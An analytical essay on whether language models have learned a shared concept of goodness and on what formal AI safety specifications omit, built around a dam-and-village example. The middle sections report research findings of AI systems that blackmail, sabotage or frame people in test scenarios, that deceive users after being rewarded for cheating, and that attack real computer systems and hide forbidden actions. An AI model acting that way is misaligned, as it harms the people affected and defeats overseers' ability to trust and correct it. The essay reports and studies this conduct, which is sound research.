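Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models went beyond predicting approval and mirroring human values, and grasped the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good. He defended this view in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns for slower AI development. He compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. The student's mistakes differ from those of someone who never understood it, and practice is much more likely to remove them.

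He has changed his mind about this twice. Until about 2012 he believed that a mind superhuman in every field would be superhuman at morality too. After AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, he concluded that strategic ability could develop without any moral sense. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability in practice is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them.

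In Vals and davidad's interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, davidad describes goodness as an attractor that does not depend on any particular kind of mind. He expects independent minds to agree on non-coercion, compassion and the relief of suffering. He doesn't expect them all to see cosmic value in offerings of incense. Nor does he expect them all to accept "one man, one vote", because it is hard to say in general what counts as one individual. His underlying argument is speculative and involves coalitions of minds in different universes that choose which other minds to simulate. Even if he is right, a burial ground may have more in common with incense than with the relief of suffering, so minds with these shared values might protect the graves only for the sake of the grieving families.

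Dalrymple also says it matters a great deal that today's leading models learned from human literature before they began to optimise for goals. Pointing a system towards the right values might take gigabits of information, and he thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to specify rewards that lead there from a random starting point. This makes his concept of Good look more like a convergent abstraction than a natural one, because the models that find it all learned from the same literature.

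AlphaZero isn't a fair counterexample, though, because it never encountered anything that could suffer. Wentworth similarly argues that people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. A better test would be a learner that has to deal with other agents and has never read human writing.

Alfour thinks that neither humans nor language models have found a natural abstraction of Good. In his view, people's moral judgement works best close to ordinary experience and fails badly elsewhere, and models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. He suspects that "morality" is several different subjects that human brains happen to bundle together. He named some developments that would count against him:

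- People reliably solve coordination problems, including the failures of democracy that voting theory can already describe.
- They work out how to raise children well, for example how much to punish and how much to praise.
- They settle some old quandaries, such as abortion, eugenics, euthanasia and prison, and the answers become common knowledge.
- They divide morality into standard parts in a way that removes much of the confusion and makes sense to most experts.
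- They write moral guidelines that people can follow without guilt or peer pressure.

Dalrymple replied that people could calculate the area of a circle and the volume of a cone many centuries before anyone defined an integral, so the lack of a definition of Good doesn't show that there is nothing to define. He suggested that the rights to life and property and the rule of law might be cases of Good that people have already worked out. Alfour answered that those rights are full of exceptions, which suggests to him that nobody really understands them. Dalrymple predicts that the confusion over classic moral dilemmas will largely disappear by 2032.

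Some of Alfour's tests are too strict, because people might know the right policy on prisons but lack the power to carry it out. The test about old quandaries is fairer, and Dalrymple's prediction provides a date for it. Alfour sensibly excludes answers that spread because language models have warped everyone's thinking. If most people consult the same few systems about euthanasia, they may come to agree even if the systems are wrong.

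The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Dalrymple says that conversations with language models about the subject largely restored his confidence, and admits that this will make some readers suspicious. He thinks that existing benchmarks measure a model's grasp of Good badly, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that anyone who spends that long with a system will adapt to it. He would give more weight to records of how models act in many real moral situations, or to the agreement of people whom both sides accept as moral experts. Alfour has the stronger argument, at least for guardian AIs, because the people below a dam can't rely on a quality that only experienced users of language models can perceive.

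### The predicate "person" in a specification

When Alfour asked for answers to hard questions, Dalrymple gave one about abortion. He said that a fetus gains moral status gradually. Abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks, and extremely severe weight after viability, when the fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour replied that the first weeks do matter morally to many people. He also doubted that viability marks an important moral difference, since most babies couldn't survive without their parents either, and he didn't think a machine that could incubate a three-month fetus would change the question much. Dalrymple agreed that early abortion isn't morally neutral, and accepted that people might treat it as a very serious matter in their own case. But he maintained that incubation technology does change the question. (He was describing what he takes to be moral truths.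 As policy, he thinks, restricting access to abortion tends not to produce the desired results.)

Their disagreement would affect even whether a plan for a dam passes. Suppose a fertility clinic in the valley stores 500 frozen embryos in its basement, and the plan for the higher reservoir has a 1 in 2,000 chance of flooding the basement. The plan's chance of injuring anyone else is still 1 in 40,000, and the limit is still 1 in 10,000. The plan fails if every embryo is a person, but passes if nobody is a person before viability. Under the second view, if engineers later build a machine that can carry an embryo to birth, the embryos arguably become viable and the plan fails, although neither the dam nor the embryos have changed.

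Dalrymple's gradual view suggests using a number instead of a yes-or-no predicate. Let each embryo count as a fraction $w$ of a person, and let the specification limit the expected number of people harmed to 1 in 10,000. If the other injuries contribute 1 in 40,000, the plan passes only if

$$\frac{500\,w}{2{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} < \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < 0.0003.$$

A weight of one thousandth blocks the plan, while a weight of one ten-thousandth allows it. Both are reasonable readings of "almost no moral weight", so an author who accepted everything Dalrymple said would still have to choose the number that determines whether the plan is allowed.

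Dalrymple and Alfour know the same biology and would agree on whether nearly any adult is a person. They share the concept of a person about as well as two people can, but the verdict depends on a part of it they don't share. If models really have grasped the Good, a guardian AI could get the missing number from one. The villagers would then have to trust the answer or check it with the same kind of argument that left Dalrymple and Alfour divided.

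### How moral training spreads

Training a model in one bad habit can make it behave worse in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the 2025 experiment that introduced the term, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes gave dangerous advice, or said that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had requested the same flawed code for a computer security class. So the models had learned more than to write bad code, and the purpose behind the code affected what they learned.

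Dalrymple takes this as evidence that good conduct can spread from narrow training too. Alfour cares very little about the finding, though he admits that his experience fine-tuning models may make it look more trivial to him than it is.

Some later results help Dalrymple's case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. This worked even with activity from the pretrained model, before assistant training. The narrow training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions. The models had probably linked many kinds of bad conduct together while learning from human text.

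But the link need not be a concept of evil. A model trained on thousands of novels can imitate how villains talk, and training it to deceive programmers may just make it more likely to play one. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting misalignment as uneven, which is a little surprising if a single concept caused it. Tests for this kind of misalignment also work best with questions on which nearly everyone agrees, so they can't show whether the same concept would settle a dispute about embryos.

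In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite effect, how well good training spreads. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

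A much smaller set of quite different examples, in which the assistant only advised a user facing a moral dilemma, worked just as well. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its conduct, whereas training directly on imitations of the test had not reduced misconduct on separate audits. This is consistent with the model learning something more general than a list of forbidden acts.

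That general concept may have come largely from Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude describes how the model should act and why. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the constitution better, and without this step the rate of misconduct was 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such documents more directly. They trained models on texts about different specifications, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about.

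If goodness were a strong attractor, identical examples of good behaviour should lead models to much the same values. The extra documents may have pushed the models away from the attractor, and more reflection might bring them back, but nobody has shown this. For now, the result suggests that the company that writes the documents has a good deal of influence over its model's concept of "good". An author who lets a guardian AI apply its own concept of wrongdoing may only be passing designer power to the company that trained the AI.

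Even models from the same company don't always express the same values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary with the model and the language. It describes the variation along four axes, each between opposing groups of values, such as emotional warmth and rigour. Models can differ in warmth without disagreeing about right and wrong, so the variation is only weak evidence against shared moral concepts.

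There is even less evidence about models from different companies. In one informal experiment, an unfunded independent researcher asked five models whether a mining company that faced no legal consequences should force an invented alien species to work unpaid. In 20 trials each, the smallest model clearly rejected the plan 10 times and the most consistent of the others 16 times, while a fifth model refused to answer at all. The researcher hoped to show that more capable models converge on better values, but two models with the same underlying tendency would differ this much by chance about one time in ten. Developers also train models to object to exploitation, so agreement would be weak evidence of what the models could have concluded without that training.

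In one trial, the smallest model correctly worked out that the aliens had preferences and social bonds, and that forced labour would override them. But it then recommended using the aliens' inner states to control them, as a competitive advantage.

A model can have a moral concept without acting on it. Dalrymple himself says that models still often try to deceive their users, and attributes much of this to coding exercises that rewarded cheating. In one of the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although a new name shouldn't change what a model knows about sabotage. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also finds that alignment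 training often generalises poorly and changes a model's character only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues therefore seem to have found a better way to train models, but not a reason to expect that understanding good behaviour will make a model behave well.

Dalrymple wouldn't yet rely on such understanding in critical systems either. He would use current models there only if they were required to work with formal verification tools, and he continues to develop those tools.

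### What the word "good" refers to

Two learners who apply "good" to different things might still be talking about the same property. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons illustrate this with an imagined planet called Moral Twin Earth. Roughly, people on Earth call an act right when it has the best consequences, while people on Moral Twin Earth call it right when it respects certain duties. Both groups use the word to praise acts and to decide what to do, and they seem to disagree about what is right. This counts against the view that a word refers to whatever property guides its use, because on that view the two groups mean different things and cannot really disagree.

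Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) used Lewis's idea that words refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use to try to solve the problem. If one moral property is much more natural than its neighbours, "right" refers to it on both planets, even if one group is badly mistaken about which acts have it. Similarly, two AI models with different moral training might give opposite verdicts on a flooded graveyard, and both verdicts could still be about the same fact.

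The solution depends on one nearby property being more natural than the others, and that property might not be the one people care about. "Produces the most pleasure" is simpler than the mixture of fairness, loyalty, kindness and respect for the dead that most people seem to mean by "good". If simpler properties are more natural, "good" could end up referring to something that hardly anyone would accept on reflection.

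A further difficulty is that people can refer to something without knowing what it is. They had a word for water long before chemists discovered its composition by testing samples. In the hard moral cases, nobody has an undisputed sample of goodness to test. A verifier has to calculate whether a plan meets a condition, and the fact that the word in the condition refers to something doesn't help with that calculation.

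John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives a reason to doubt that outsiders could identify moral properties at all. An outsider who observes a community carefully, but doesn't understand what it admires or why, could list everything its members have described with a word like "cruel" or "brave". McDowell argues that the items on the list may have nothing in common except how they look to someone who understands the community's outlook. If so, the outsider would have no idea how to apply the word to a new case. Philosophers call such concepts shapeless.

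Desecration seems to be an example of a moral concept that a purely physical description does not capture. A mechanical digger might open forty graves in a churchyard because the families have asked for a reburial on higher ground, or to make room for a car park. An observer who recorded only the movement of soil and bones would see no difference, but only the second case is desecration. Flooding a churchyard is also desecration, though it looks nothing like digging up graves.

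Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then mostly agree about new ones, which would be impossible unless the cases shared a pattern that can be described without mentioning values. This is a good argument that a pattern exists. But its description might be so long and irregular that no learner would notice the pattern without already caring about cruelty, or at least understanding people who do.

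Language models apply "cruel" and "desecration" to new cases rather well. This doesn't refute McDowell, because a language model isn't an outsider in his sense. It was trained on millions of pages by people who explain what they admire and what disgusts them. McDowell requires an observer to understand an outlook, not to share it, so he can accept that a model might classify desecrations correctly and still be entirely willing to commit them.

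A system that had learned only from ground vibrations or radar would be closer to his outsider. If he is right, it could record the valley for a thousand years without forming the concept of desecration, and greater intelligence might not help. This wouldn't contradict Dunaway and McPherson, because a moral property could be highly natural and still have no recognisable shape in physical terms. Everyone would then be talking about the same thing, but an auditor's learners would never find it in data about the river.

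### Agreement after reflection

Dalrymple expects people who start from different values to converge if they think long and clearly enough. If they also acted on their conclusions, it would matter much less who wrote a specification. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports that a surprising number of its early readers thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and bring most of it about, though Forethought itself disagrees.

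People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought attributes this to the fact that these things help people achieve almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want a cure for malaria. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, and the second would see little value in that. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

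Forethought doesn't find past moral progress reassuring either. People today judge the past by modern values, so they naturally think that values have improved. The spread of liberal values might have depended on which countries industrialised first and won wars, or on economic conditions that advanced AI will end. Also, enslaved people and women campaigned for their own rights, but chickens can't, and developers might design digital minds that never complain.

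Forethought also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts. If moral facts exist, most people may find them strange, and may ignore them or avoid learning them. If they don't exist, each person can only reflect in the way that seems best to them, which involves too many choices for people to be likely to converge. Two people might both conclude that only the total amount of pleasure matters, and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is the most pleasant.

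The case for optimism is that many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which advanced AI could correct. Forethought accepts that this argument is partly persuasive. But people may choose AI advisers that share their starting assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers, and many may not want to follow the conclusions a wiser version of themselves would reach.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and think much work on AI alignment implicitly relies on it. They would treat lasting disagreement as normal, let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, and divide authority among many overlapping institutions. For the valley, that would mean asking which decisions about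 the dam belong to the village and which to the country as a whole, instead of looking for a concept of wrongdoing that both would eventually share.

This seems a safer assumption for anyone who has to write a specification soon, because convergence after a million years of reflection wouldn't help anyone decide next year's plan for the reservoir. But Forethought's doubts are mostly about whether people would agree on what would make the long-term future nearly as good as it could be, which is a very demanding kind of agreement. A safety specification requires people to agree only on what to prevent.

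### A short list of safety concepts

Dalrymple's earlier work tried to avoid needing a concept of goodness. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and leaving the harder questions about values for later. He calls the central assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning what is forbidden, permitted or required). He set it out, under the name davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that his ARIA thesis has largely replaced.

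According to the hypothesis, people can find a set of features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ that they understand and that a world model can calculate for any possible course of events $\tau$ over a limited period. Each feature is 0 when nothing has gone wrong in that respect, and negative otherwise. The set has to meet two conditions:

1. If every $f_i(\tau)$ is close to 0, humanity is very probably safe from an existential catastrophe.
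2. Some plan that uses available technology has a high probability of keeping every $f_i(\tau)$ at 0.

Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Forbidding every change to the world would satisfy the first and make the second impossible. Forbidding only nuclear explosions would make the second easy to meet but fail the first, because it would leave out engineered diseases. Dalrymple compares the features to laws, which have reduced harm by clearly defining certain bad acts without defining a good life.

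He was optimistic largely because Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress in formalising boundaries, such as the skin of an animal or the membrane of a cell. In Critch's version, the world at time $t$ has four parts. For a person, the inside $V_t$ includes the organs and thoughts. The passive boundary $P_t$ consists of the channels through which the world normally affects the person, such as the eyes, ears and mouth, and the active boundary $A_t$ of those through which the person affects the world, such as the hands and voice. Everything else is the environment $E_t$. The boundary is intact from the outside when

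$$I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}\,;\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the information that two things share. In words, someone who already knows the state of the person and of the passive boundary can't predict the person's next state any better by also looking at the environment. A knife in the back breaks the condition, because its position helps to predict what will happen to the person's organs and it doesn't get there through the eyes, ears or mouth.

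The person's present state and passive boundary together account for everything the environment could reveal about the person a moment later, which is close to the definition of a mediator in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. That makes boundaries plausible candidates for natural abstractions, since a learner with limited memory can model the inside and the outside separately and track only what passes between them.

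Finding a boundary doesn't settle what may pass through it. Poisoned water enters through the mouth and propaganda through the eyes and ears, so neither breaks the condition. One reader of Dalrymple's list raised the case of AI systems that drive people insane with persuasive messages. The reader doubted that anyone could formally forbid this without a complete account of human values, because doing so requires distinguishing manipulation from a good argument.

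Dalrymple replied that his design would keep the most capable AI system in isolation, where it could not argue with anybody, and accept only plans from it, with proofs that they meet the specification. The specification would also penalise plans that make the world diverge from how it would have gone without powerful AI. Because the world model would represent human decisions as deeply uncertain, the surest way to keep people's lives on that course would be to leave people alone. The reader then asked how to define divergence, given that any useful act has side effects that spread indefinitely.

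That question matters in the dam example. Suppose the operator's AI system sends each household a friendly, accurate message about the advantages of moving to town, timed for the week after a funeral. The villagers may well move away as a result. A measure of divergence strict enough to rule out this message might also rule out an ordinary public notice about the reservoir.

The boundary formula also leaves open whose boundaries count. A person has one, but so do a tumour, a bacterium and a company. An embryo's boundary lies inside its mother's, and the formula finds both without giving a reason to favour either. Surgery also crosses a boundary, but it is acceptable if the patient has agreed to it. A specification would therefore need a predicate for consent, and consent given freely may look much the same from outside as consent given out of fear. McDowell's problem returns here, although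 in a smaller area than it would in a definition of goodness.

The short list still looks much more achievable than a shared concept of Good. It needs concepts such as being alive, being injured and having enough to eat, which are close to those Wentworth thinks are probably natural. Dalrymple would also show people simulated consequences of plans to check whether the specification omits anything. A list like this might be enough to prevent human extinction.

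That is not true of the valley, because flooding one village would not endanger humanity's survival. A rule about people's bodies would protect the villagers from drowning. A wider rule might also protect the village, if its households affect one another much more than outsiders affect them and the rule's author counts that as a boundary. But the dead in a burial ground neither sense nor act on anything, so the flood would cross no boundary of theirs. Their graves would be protected only if the author had some other reason to include them.

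## What happens to values outside the convergent concepts

A specification that includes only the concepts diverse learners share will omit other values besides those about graves. Some of the omitted values are easy to write down once somebody asks for them, but others don't have words yet. A remedy that works for the first kind may not help with the second.

### Why a value falls outside

Some values concern one particular thing. Suppose a widow wants her husband's grave left where it is and would not accept a better-kept grave elsewhere in exchange. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people often have good reason to cherish an existing thing even when they could replace it with a slightly better one. A learner forms concepts by grouping similar things, so it tends to leave out what distinguishes this grave from the one beside it.

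Some values also fall outside the convergent concepts because they depend on a law or practice. Some families might hold a right to graze sheep on the reservoir's shore from May to September. A camera would record the same grass and sheep if the families were trespassing. A learner trained on legal records could find the right, but parliament could abolish it.

A learner with limited memory may also drop a value because few people hold it. If a dozen people in a country of millions regard a spring as holy, a model of the country predicts almost as well without representing their belief.

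People who dispute a value may share the concept and still disagree about where it applies. For example, a dam operator who suddenly lowers the river can strand trout on the gravel. Everyone involved may know what pain is, yet disagree about whether trout feel it or whether their pain should count.

People may suffer a loss before anyone has named it. In the early 2000s the Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined "solastalgia" for the distress of people whose surroundings deteriorate while they still live there. He had been studying residents of the Hunter Valley, where open-cut coal mines were spreading. Someone writing rules for a mine there in 1990 could not have looked up the concept, although some residents presumably already felt the distress.

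Most of these values can still go into a specification. A concept that lacks Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, like the burial ground in the four-bit example, may still translate. An author can also build it into a guardian AI without waiting for the system to learn it. Specifying the widow's grave takes only map coordinates, and specifying the grazing right takes a boundary and two dates.

A value is inexpressible in an ontology only when the ontology describes two situations identically even though they differ in that value, as the narrow ontology did with the dry and the flooded burial ground. An unnamed value is harder to deal with, because nobody can look for such a pair until someone has noticed the difference.

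### How an optimiser trades away what a specification omits

The plan for the higher reservoir passed the narrow specification because no clause mentioned graves. Such plans might be uncommon if AI systems proposed plans at random, but the systems under guard search for the plan that scores best on their own objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this kind of search can systematically destroy whatever the objective leaves out.

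For example, suppose the valley has 12 units of land, with 4 for the reservoir, 4 for farms and 4 for the village and its burial ground. Each use is worth the square root of the land it gets, so the first few units matter most. An AI system then divides the land to get the most value from electricity and crops, the only two goods its objective names. It gives them 6 units each and the village none:

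$$\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{4} = 6, \qquad \sqrt{6}+\sqrt{6}+\sqrt{0} \approx 4.90$$

The score on the two named goods rises from 4 to 4.90, while the total value falls from 6 to 4.90.

In the general model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can name only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. More of any attribute is better, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed attribute were above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it to increase a named one and raise its score, so the optimisation would not have converged.

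They note that this result alone does not make the outcome bad. If the village had started with 11 units of land and the other two uses with half a unit each, the total would have been about 4.73, and the same optimisation would have raised it to 4.90. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the valley the loss is limited because the village's land can't fall below zero.

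Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. The system improves the overall outcome at first, then makes it worse than it was at the start. In the simulation, this happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

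NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. One limitation is that the attributes must compete. A burial ground is at risk because it lies where the water would go, but the villagers' songs don't take up any land. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it has only one person, who enjoys all the goods. In the valley, the people who want electricity and crops gain while the villagers lose everything they had, so a fall from 6 to 4.90 understates the villagers' loss.

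### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues cite this work and design around part of the problem. They do not allow a safety specification to contain a score that can rise without limit. They explain that it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. Unlike an instruction to grow as much as possible, a rule requiring at least 4 units of farmland is fully satisfied once there are 4 units.

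To test this with the 12 units, suppose the specification now sets minimums for electricity and crops but still doesn't mention the village. The land starts out equally divided, and the numbers below are the final amounts for electricity, crops and the village.

| Minimum for each named good | System that takes only what it needs | System that maximises electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4, 4, 4 (total 6) | 8, 4, 0 (total 4.83) |
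| 5 units | 5, 5, 2 (total 5.89) | 7, 5, 0 (total 4.88) |
| 6 units | 6, 6, 0 (total 4.90) | 6, 6, 0 (total 4.90) |

The reply works for the first system as long as the minimums are modest, but it fails for the second, which takes all the village's land at every minimum. A guardian AI only checks plans. The operator's system proposes them, and it usually has a further aim, such as more electricity. The operator could ask for a fixed amount of electricity instead, but if the operator also wants the cheapest plan, the system is optimising again and will take the village's land whenever that land costs least. To protect what the specification omits, designers would have to limit the aims of the guarded system too.

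### Omissions in forests, statistics and law

The political scientist James C. Scott describes an early case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests for commercial timber yield alone. Their tables left out the grazing, fodder, kindling and medicinal plants that peasants took from the same woods. The foresters then made the forests more like the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting spruce or pine in straight rows. The first planting grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. In later plantings even the timber yield fell, in some places by a fifth or more.

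The peasants' losses fit the theorem, because every omitted use competed with timber for the same ground. The later fall in yield doesn't fit, because the goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only compete, whereas timber also depended on things the foresters had cleared away. An operator therefore has a selfish reason to find out about some omissions, such as the silt that will eventually fill the reservoir, but not about graves, which don't affect the turbines.

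Official classifications usually have a category for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. *Residual Categories*, by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010), looks at the standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 groups labelled "not elsewhere classified". An occupation went into one of these groups if too few people had it. Star points out that by this rule the prime minister's job would count as insignificant, and that a similar rule for diseases would hide a few cases of bubonic plague. Statisticians can sensibly merge categories because they are rare, but rarity is a poor guide to importance.

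Star's main example is the start of the AIDS epidemic. In the late 1970s, doctors in San Francisco began to see Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer they knew mainly from elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, in otherwise healthy younger men. Many of the patients were gay, and one early name for the condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". Cases in patients who were not gay men, such as people infected through blood transfusions, remained unexplained for several years. Most health officials also took years to acknowledge that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends. The category described many of the early cases correctly but made the others harder to recognize.

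Adding a category can hurt people too. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) argues that every category unavoidably favours some point of view and silences another. In October 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its statistics, including the census. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared it would blur distinctions that policies depended on. Each side could reasonably say that the other's preferred form would make it less visible.

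In all these cases somebody could have described what was missing. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses people who can't, such as Carmita Wood. Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s, after eight years, because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to give a reason for leaving. She didn't know what to call what had happened, so she wrote that her reasons were personal, and the authorities turned her down. She then met other women with similar experiences, and in 1975 a group of them settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls the earlier gap a hermeneutical injustice, because women had played too small a part in making the shared concepts, which therefore served them badly when they needed to explain themselves.

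Some philosophers think this underrates the women. Rebecca Mason argues that people in Wood's position can understand their own experience quite well, and that the problem is a dominant vocabulary that lacks words for what they know. The disagreement matters for a guardian AI because, if Mason is right, an author could often fill a gap by asking the people concerned and believing their answer. If the people themselves lack the concept, as Fricker suggests, they first need time to talk to one another. Star makes the related point that one isolated person can't start the kind of movement that gets a category changed. Star's example is an adolescent who had Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979 and knew of nobody else with it.

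### Predicates learned from examples

People can often point to things they can't define. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use neural networks as predicates, so the villagers could mark fifty places that must not flood, and a network could learn to recognise similar places elsewhere.

This would help with values that people recognise but can't put into rules, but much less with rare values, which supply few examples, and with disputed ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that the usual way of training on people's comparisons implicitly assumes a shared human intuition that statistics can recover. If half the annotators would protect the stranded trout and half would not, there is no shared intuition to recover. The training procedure will still produce a boundary, which will depend on who the annotators were and how the procedure weighted their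 answers.

Power therefore moves from the person who writes the definition to the people who choose the examples and the annotators. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have a say at this stage, including people who never label anything but care about which labels exist and whose labels count. Public input is less useful if nobody can interpret the result. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a reward function learned from people's behaviour is typically not interpretable, and that even unlimited data usually fail to determine it uniquely. A villager could dispute a written definition that excluded the holy spring, but would find it much harder to detect and dispute the same exclusion in several million network weights.

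### Protecting whatever is already there

A more cautious rule would forbid an AI system from changing anything that its specification doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in the score of a system that follows this rule is a real gain, provided its objective correctly values the attributes it names. With the village fixed at 4 units, the system can only move the other 8 between electricity and crops, so it can't raise its score by taking units from the village.

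They also admit that the rule would be hard to apply in practice, because the set of unmentioned attributes is large and mostly unknown. A designer could instead limit the overall change to the world, much as Dalrymple proposed, but would then have to make another choice of concepts and weights, such as how much a flooded grave counts compared with a metre of moved gravel.

Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA keeps a narrower version of the idea, the comparison with doing nothing from Dalrymple's sample formula. The comparison stops an author from blaming the AI system for harm that would have occurred anyway. But it applies only to outcomes that the specification counts as harmful, so it does not protect a value that the specification does not name.

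Default protection also favours whoever is already doing well. Suppose a rich estate holds 10 of the 12 units and the other two uses have 1 each. The total is about 5.16, and no plan can raise it if the estate's share must stay fixed. An equal division would give 6. Cohen's defence of existing things doesn't cover this case, because he wanted to conserve what is valuable and saw no such value in an injustice.

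Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a solution in which a person keeps changing the objective. At each step the person names the attribute where an extra unit would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and the system holds everything else constant. Starting from 10, 1 and 1, the first step divides 11 units equally between the estate and one of the other uses, which raises the total to 5.69. The next step raises it to 5.95, and further steps approach 6. This solves the problem of an objective that can hold only a few concepts at a time, but not the problem of a missing concept, because the person picking the attributes must already know about all of them. The method also gives that person a great deal of power.

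Their guarantees also need the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react. A village can rewrite next month's rule about water levels, but it can't undo a flood that has destroyed its graves. A guardian AI could at least list the large changes its world model predicts that no clause of the specification covers, and wait for someone to review them. That would catch anything the modellers included but the specification's author forgot, such as a burial ground that is on the map but in none of the rules.

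### Leaving the rest to other institutions

If Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is right, a specification could cover only a short list of catastrophes. The guardian AI would check whether a dam would cause deaths or injuries, and planners, courts and elected councils would decide how to weigh its effects on graves, grazing and trout.

The best reason for this division is that such institutions can hear arguments in ordinary language, including new arguments. Lawyers could use the term "sexual harassment" without anyone formalising it first. In 1986, eleven years after the Cornell group chose the term, the US Supreme Court held that a hostile working environment could count as sex discrimination. That was a long wait for the people affected, but a specification with a fixed ontology would never have included the concept unless someone rewrote it.

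Under a minimal specification, the author loses power to judges and planners, and to anyone who can afford to argue in front of them. Where courts and planning offices are weak, the operator gains the most power. An operator might also present the guardian AI's certificate as proof that the dam is safe in every respect, even though the certificate covers only deaths and injuries. Planners would also struggle to keep up, because an office with four staff can examine a few schemes a year, while an AI system could submit hundreds of revised plans in a week, each with a valid proof.

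For Bachmann and colleagues, the first decision is whether anybody should use an AI system for the task at all. A village that could refuse an automated operator would not need to list in advance everything the operator might damage. ARIA's programme has also funded work on connecting AI systems to existing law, including a project on "law-following AI" led by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. Such work would help the families with the grazing right, which the law already recognises, but the people with the holy spring would first have to win legal recognition for it.

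### Local additions and the problem of vetoes

A country could adopt a shared core of rules about injury, property and water flow and let each valley add its own predicates, instead of relying on other institutions. The villagers would add the burial ground and the spring. This suits attachments to particular places better than any general concept does, because the people who have them can name the places.

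Someone still has to represent the valley's residents. If landowners run the village council, it may protect the churchyard and neglect the tenants' spring. The state also has to decide what counts as a local community, and any community it doesn't recognise is left with only the core. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who set safety limits report who defined them and whether the limits suppress some populations more than others. It would be useful to report the same information for the core and for each addition to it.

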